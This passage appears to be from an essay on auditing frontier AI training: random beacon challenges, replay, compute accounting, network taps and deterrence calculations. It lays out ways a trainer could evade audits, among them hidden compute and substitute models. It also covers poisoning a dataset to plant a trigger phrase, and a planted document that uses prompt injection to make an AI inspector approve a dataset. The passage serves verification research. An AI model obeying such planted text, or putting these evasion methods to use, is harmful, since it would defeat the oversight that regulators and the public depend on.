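The design could instead take its challenge from outside, as Su and colleagues do in OVIG. After each stretch of training, the trainer would send the auditor the latest link in her chain of records. A hash of this link and the next value from a named beacon would then select the updates. The NIST beacon project describes the same procedure for audit samples, according to *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026).

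The decision would then need no secret, and copying the machine wouldn't help the trainer, because the copy can't contain a beacon value that doesn't exist yet. An auditor who distrusts one beacon can combine several, as *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) suggests, as long as no operator can choose a value after seeing the others.

However, the trainer would have to keep more data. At present, the software can discard an update's starting state almost immediately unless it selects that update. If an update takes a tenth of a second and the beacon publishes a value every 30 seconds, 300 updates pass between values. For a model of 2.02 billion parameters trained with Adam, one saved state takes up about 24 gigabytes, so 300 would take up 7.3 terabytes.

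Liu and Sharma already describe storing a state only at intervals and retraining from there to the selected update. Storing every tenth state would reduce the total to about 730 gigabytes. The software would run an average of 5.5 updates for each one it checks, so checking 1 percent of updates would add 5.5 percent to the computation. If each update took three seconds, only ten would run between beacon values, and one saved state would cover them.

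Replaying one in every 100 stretches in full would bring the extra computation back to 1 percent, because the trainer would need only the state at the start of each stretch. But she could put all her altered updates in the same stretch. With 250 of them in a stretch of 300 updates, she would escape detection 99 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent if the beacon selected updates individually.

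A beacon also leaves the replay on the trainer's machine. If her own software reports the result, she can still falsify it with a stolen signing key. To avoid relying on that key, either the auditor would have to replay the selected updates himself, which requires her data, or she would have to prove in zero knowledge that she computed them correctly. Either way, only the selected 1 percent of updates would need the heavy computation.

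## What can a cheating trainer still get past a fair random audit?

A trainer can still cheat even if her commitment is binding and nobody can predict the challenge. She can cheat in only a few steps, which the sample will probably miss, or cheat somewhere the record doesn't cover, where no sample can find it. Proposals for international agreements therefore supplement replay with other evidence, such as chip counts, devices on network cables and interviews with staff. They also rely on penalties, but a penalty that deters a company from cheating a customer may not deter a state.

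### One false stretch

A random sample will probably miss a single falsified stretch of training, and one stretch may be enough to do harm. Su and colleagues changed ten chosen answers in an image classifier by tampering with only 100 of the 10,000 training steps for each answer. The same attack changed all ten chosen answers in a language model, and the model's accuracy at predicting the next token rose by 0.024 percentage points.

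A trainer could also train an approved model openly and a forbidden one secretly, then join the two runs in her record. Only the stretch that contains the join would fail a replay. The auditor can make this trick much riskier by opening a random sample plus the stretches in which the weights moved farthest, as in Proof-of-Learning. To avoid one large jump, the trainer would have to spread the change over many stretches, and the random sample would then probably include one of them.

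A random audit can miss small targeted changes. To find a single one reliably, the auditor would have to replay nearly the whole run or get a proof that covers every step, which still takes too much computation for a large model.

### Computing outside the record

Even by replaying every step of the declared run, an auditor can't detect a secret run on other machines. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore ask separately whether declared computing follows the rules and whether any large-scale computing went undeclared.

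For known data centres, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe *compute accounting*. The operator keeps a register of what the chips did, and the auditor checks it, partly by re-running some of the jobs. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, and the operator can explain 95 percent of their time:

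```
10,000 chips × 8,760 hours                   = 87.6 million chip-hours a year
5% unexplained                               = 4.38 million chip-hours
× 3,600 seconds × 4·10^14 operations         = 6.3 × 10^24 operations a year
```

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for models with systemic risk at about 10^25 operations, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note. The unexplained time would be enough for that many operations in 19 months. Better algorithms also produce a more capable model from the same chip-hours. For this reason, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that a lasting halt to frontier development would have to cover algorithms and data as well as chips.

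A trainer can hide computing by overstating how long a job takes, even if every result in the register is right. If a job needs eight days and she declares ten, a replay still confirms the result, and she has two days for secret computing. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem. To catch it, the auditor would need a good estimate of how fast the job could run on that cluster and how much power it should draw, which he could compare with power meter readings.

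Chips in a hidden building don't appear in any register. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through their narrow supply chain than search for secret data centres. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to ensure that none leave. New chips might also prove their location by how quickly they answer signals from servers around the world, but this check depends on a long-lived secret, because anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location.

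*Beyond Training* (2026) describes training methods that need so little communication that each site can look like it is doing ordinary computing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that such training will lose little efficiency, so an agreement has to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

### What leaves a monitored data centre

Network taps can address secret work on known machines without detecting it. In the scheme of *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, all traffic passes through a device that records commitments to it. The auditor then picks outputs at random, and the operator must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts them well. Any part of an output that the computation can't predict could carry hidden information, so good predictions limit how much of the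 secret work's results can leave. This doesn't directly prevent secret computing, only the removal of its results, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) acknowledges of a similar design.

The operator might still send data out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is much easier to keep such channels below kilobits per second than to close them completely. That may be enough to keep large models from being sent out. At one kilobit per second, a trillion-parameter model with one byte per parameter would take about 250 years to send, though a short description of a new training method would take only seconds.

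*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a test that would show that a data centre isn't training a frontier model, without revealing what it is doing. The test relies on *compartmentalization*, meaning that the work can be split into small independent jobs. Answering users' requests naturally has this property, and frontier training necessarily lacks it. An answer depends only on a fixed model and one prompt, which takes up about four megabytes even at a million tokens, whereas a training step depends on everything the model has learned so far, which is about 12 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model trained with Adam. A trainer therefore can't break her run into small jobs that look like answers, and the paper argues that this holds even for training methods designed to beat the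 test.

Such a test would complement replay well, because auditors could replay the declared training runs and use the test everywhere else. Reinforcement learning is a harder case because, according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, much of it consists of letting the model attempt tasks and scoring the attempts, which looks like ordinary use. A developer could do 95 percent of the computing this way on monitored servers and the other 5 percent in secret. But the monitored servers would need each new version of the model, so a limit on loading new weights should slow the developer down.

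### Honest records that mislead

A trainer might carry out the declared training run faithfully and then serve her customers a different model. Every replay would succeed, so the auditor also has to compare the final checkpoint with the model in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a chip that can show which code and weights it is running, though they doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. The model in use is often a rounded or further-trained copy of the final checkpoint, so each of these changes needs its own record.

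The auditor can also recompute a random sample of the answers that customers receive. By Cankaya's figures, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of revealing a substitute model that gives 1 percent of the answers, but only a 26 percent chance if it gives 0.1 percent. The sample wouldn't include any answers from a substitute that the trainer runs for a few users on a separate machine.

She could also train several models and declare only the most convenient one. Suppose a regulator forbids models that score above a limit on a test of dangerous abilities, and each version she trains has a one in ten chance of scoring below it by luck. If she makes 20 versions, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will pass. Repeating a frontier run 20 times would be far too expensive, but she could train one base model and vary only the short final phase. Sampling more of the declared version doesn't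 help. To catch this, the auditor needs her to register each run before it starts, and needs chip accounts tight enough to expose any she leaves out. Honest developers also abandon many runs, so an abandoned run isn't proof of cheating, but the auditor should know how many there were.

A commitment to the training data fixes the files without showing what they contain or where they came from. If the data are poisoned, a correct replay reproduces the effects of the poison. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a trigger phrase. An auditor who reads 10,000 random documents from a dataset of 100 million has a 2.5 percent chance of seeing at least one of those 250, and might not recognise it.

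Software could screen every document instead, and the commitment stops the trainer from removing any first. Cankaya suggests using AI models as inspectors, but he warns that they would have to resist *prompt injection*, which is text written to take control of a model that reads it. A trainer could plant a document that tells the inspector to approve the dataset. Baker and colleagues also call for tests that detect data and code designed to fool partial replays. Screening the text can't show that the trainer had the right to use it, or that she didn't generate it with a forbidden model. To check those things, an auditor needs records from the source or an employee who is willing to talk.

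### When the trainer can't open a record

A record the trainer can't produce has to count as false, as in the ledger audit. Cankaya's design includes this rule. Baker and colleagues cite a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can presume that a state which refuses to cooperate has broken the rules. Under such a rule, sampling works as well against missing records as against false ones.

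The rule is hard on honest trainers with unreliable storage. If a trainer loses 0.5 percent of her records and the auditor asks for 1,000, she fails 99.3 percent of the time. But if her training gives identical results each time, she can rebuild a lost checkpoint by re-running from an earlier one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues explain that she must then keep everything an auditor would need for a replay, including details of how the chips ordered and rounded their sums. The auditor can give her a deadline for rebuilding the checkpoint instead of judging whether her excuse is true.

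### What states would add to replay

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. They intend each layer, if fully developed, to verify compliance on its own. Replay is part of the layers that use external devices.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | What each chip computed | States may not trust the suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
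| Network taps | Traffic that the declared work doesn't explain | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Chip time missing from the accounts | Replaying the declared work probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Hidden sites, undeclared runs, misdescribed data | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | The same | Accomplices may lie successfully |
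| National intelligence | The same | Other states can't easily check the findings |

The last three could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Harack and colleagues likewise judge that states can't yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. States would need special-purpose hardware in the data centres and another data centre, checked by all sides, where they can examine private records. Scher and Thiergart add that closer access, such as physical inspection, can often make up for technology that isn't ready.

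### When honest training pays

An audit that misses some cheating can still deter it. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) applies this idea to cryptographic protocols. Cryptographers had usually assumed either that the parties follow the protocol or that they will do anything to break it. The paper instead considers a *covert adversary*, who is willing to cheat, but not if she is likely to be caught.

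*Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) calls the probability of catching a cheater the *deterrence factor*, and notes that in the original covert model the victim can't prove the cheating to anyone else. Asharov and Orlandi added such proofs in 2012. A public audit can also provide them, since anyone can compare a signed commitment, a beacon value and a failed replay. But they would need the data to run the replay, and a state would be reluctant to show it.

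Su and colleagues give an exact condition for their audit of outsourced training. The provider receives a reward *R* if it passes. If it fails, it loses the reward and a penalty *L* from its deposit. Honest training pays better than cheating if

```
(p − f)·(R + L)  >  S + (1 − p)·V
```

Here *p* is the probability that the audit catches the cheating, and *f* is the probability that an honest provider fails. *S* is the money that cheating saves, and *V* is whatever else the cheater gains by succeeding.

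Suppose the job pays $1,000, honest training costs $600, and honest providers fail 0.5 percent of the time. A provider that fakes half the work saves $300, but 25 checks will almost certainly catch it. The lost reward alone is then enough to deter it. Now suppose a competitor offers the provider $1,000 to sabotage one stretch out of 500. This saves nothing, and the audit catches it 5 percent of the time:

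```
(0.05 − 0.005)·(1,000 + L)  >  0 + 0.95·1,000
                        L   >  about $20,100
```

The penalty has to be twenty times the fee, but it also has an upper limit, because an honest provider sometimes fails and has to pay it. If *L* is above $79,000, an honest provider loses money on average and should turn the job down. So if the bribe is more than about $3,800, no penalty can both deter the sabotage and leave the job worth taking at that price. The owner would have to check more stretches or pay more.

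In Su and colleagues' example, the listed deposit falls from $2,436 when the committee checks 1 percent of the stretches to $493 at 5 percent and $256 at 10 percent. Each figure is about $24 divided by the share checked, plus the committee's fee, which is what the deposit would be if honest providers never failed. When the committee checks 1 percent, allowing for a 0.5 percent failure rate would roughly double the deposit.

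### A violation that no penalty can deter

The condition assumes that the cheat compares gains and losses in money, and that somebody can collect the penalty. Both assumptions may fail when the cheat is a state. A state won't hand over a deposit as large as the stakes, so the penalty is whatever other states are willing to impose, such as sanctions or an end to the agreement.

If we leave out false alarms and saved costs, the condition for deterrence becomes

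```
p  >  V / (V + everything the cheat would lose)
```

A 5 percent chance of detection deters a state only if it would gain less from cheating than a nineteenth of what it would lose if caught. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to exceed 90 percent. A government that believes one secret model would give it a lasting military advantage may expect to be strong enough afterwards to ignore any penalty. The auditor then has to catch the violation before the model is finished, so he should issue challenges throughout the training run, not only at the end.

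Large secret projects are easier to deter than this calculation suggests, because they have to stay hidden from every kind of check for as long as they last. If each of the six layers independently had an even chance of exposing a project, it would escape all of them 1.6 percent of the time. Cankaya makes a similar argument, but notes that a state could practise on a copy of the monitoring equipment and use only methods that had worked reliably. One weakness might also defeat several layers at once. The estimate is more convincing for a hidden data centre with hundreds of staff than for a few altered steps in a declared run.

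### Faults that look like cheating

A replay can fail even when nobody cheated. A cosmic ray, for example, can flip a bit in a chip's memory, making the committed checkpoint differ from the replay. Cankaya warns that cheats will blame malfunctions if the auditor accepts that excuse, but that the agreement will soon collapse if the auditor treats every mismatch as a violation. He cites the mistaken certainty about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

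Even a reliable audit can leave real doubt about whether a trainer who failed it cheated. Suppose one trainer in 100 cheats, the audit catches 95 percent of cheats, and 1 percent of honest trainers fail because of a hardware fault. Among 10,000 trainers, 95 cheats and 99 honest trainers would fail. If they all blamed their hardware, about half would be telling the truth.

If the auditor's own machine made the error, a replay on another machine will match the checkpoint. An error in the original run is harder to explain, because every correct replay will disagree with the checkpoint. If the trainer also committed to intermediate results within each step, both sides can look for the first one that differs. A single wrong number there suggests a fault, while a whole batch of different inputs doesn't.

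Counting failures also helps. If faults spoil one stretch in 1,000 and the auditor checks 1,000 stretches, he should expect about one failure. Five or more would occur by chance only about once in 270 audits. But a single failure could also come from a trainer who altered one stretch that the auditor happened to check.

Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that reliably ends in a finding of either error or malice. He suggests testing the system first to learn which false alarms are typical. He does not specify what the investigations would involve, which he considers partly a political question. The investigations would probably require the trainer to reveal more of her data than the original audit did, so even an honest state might refuse them.
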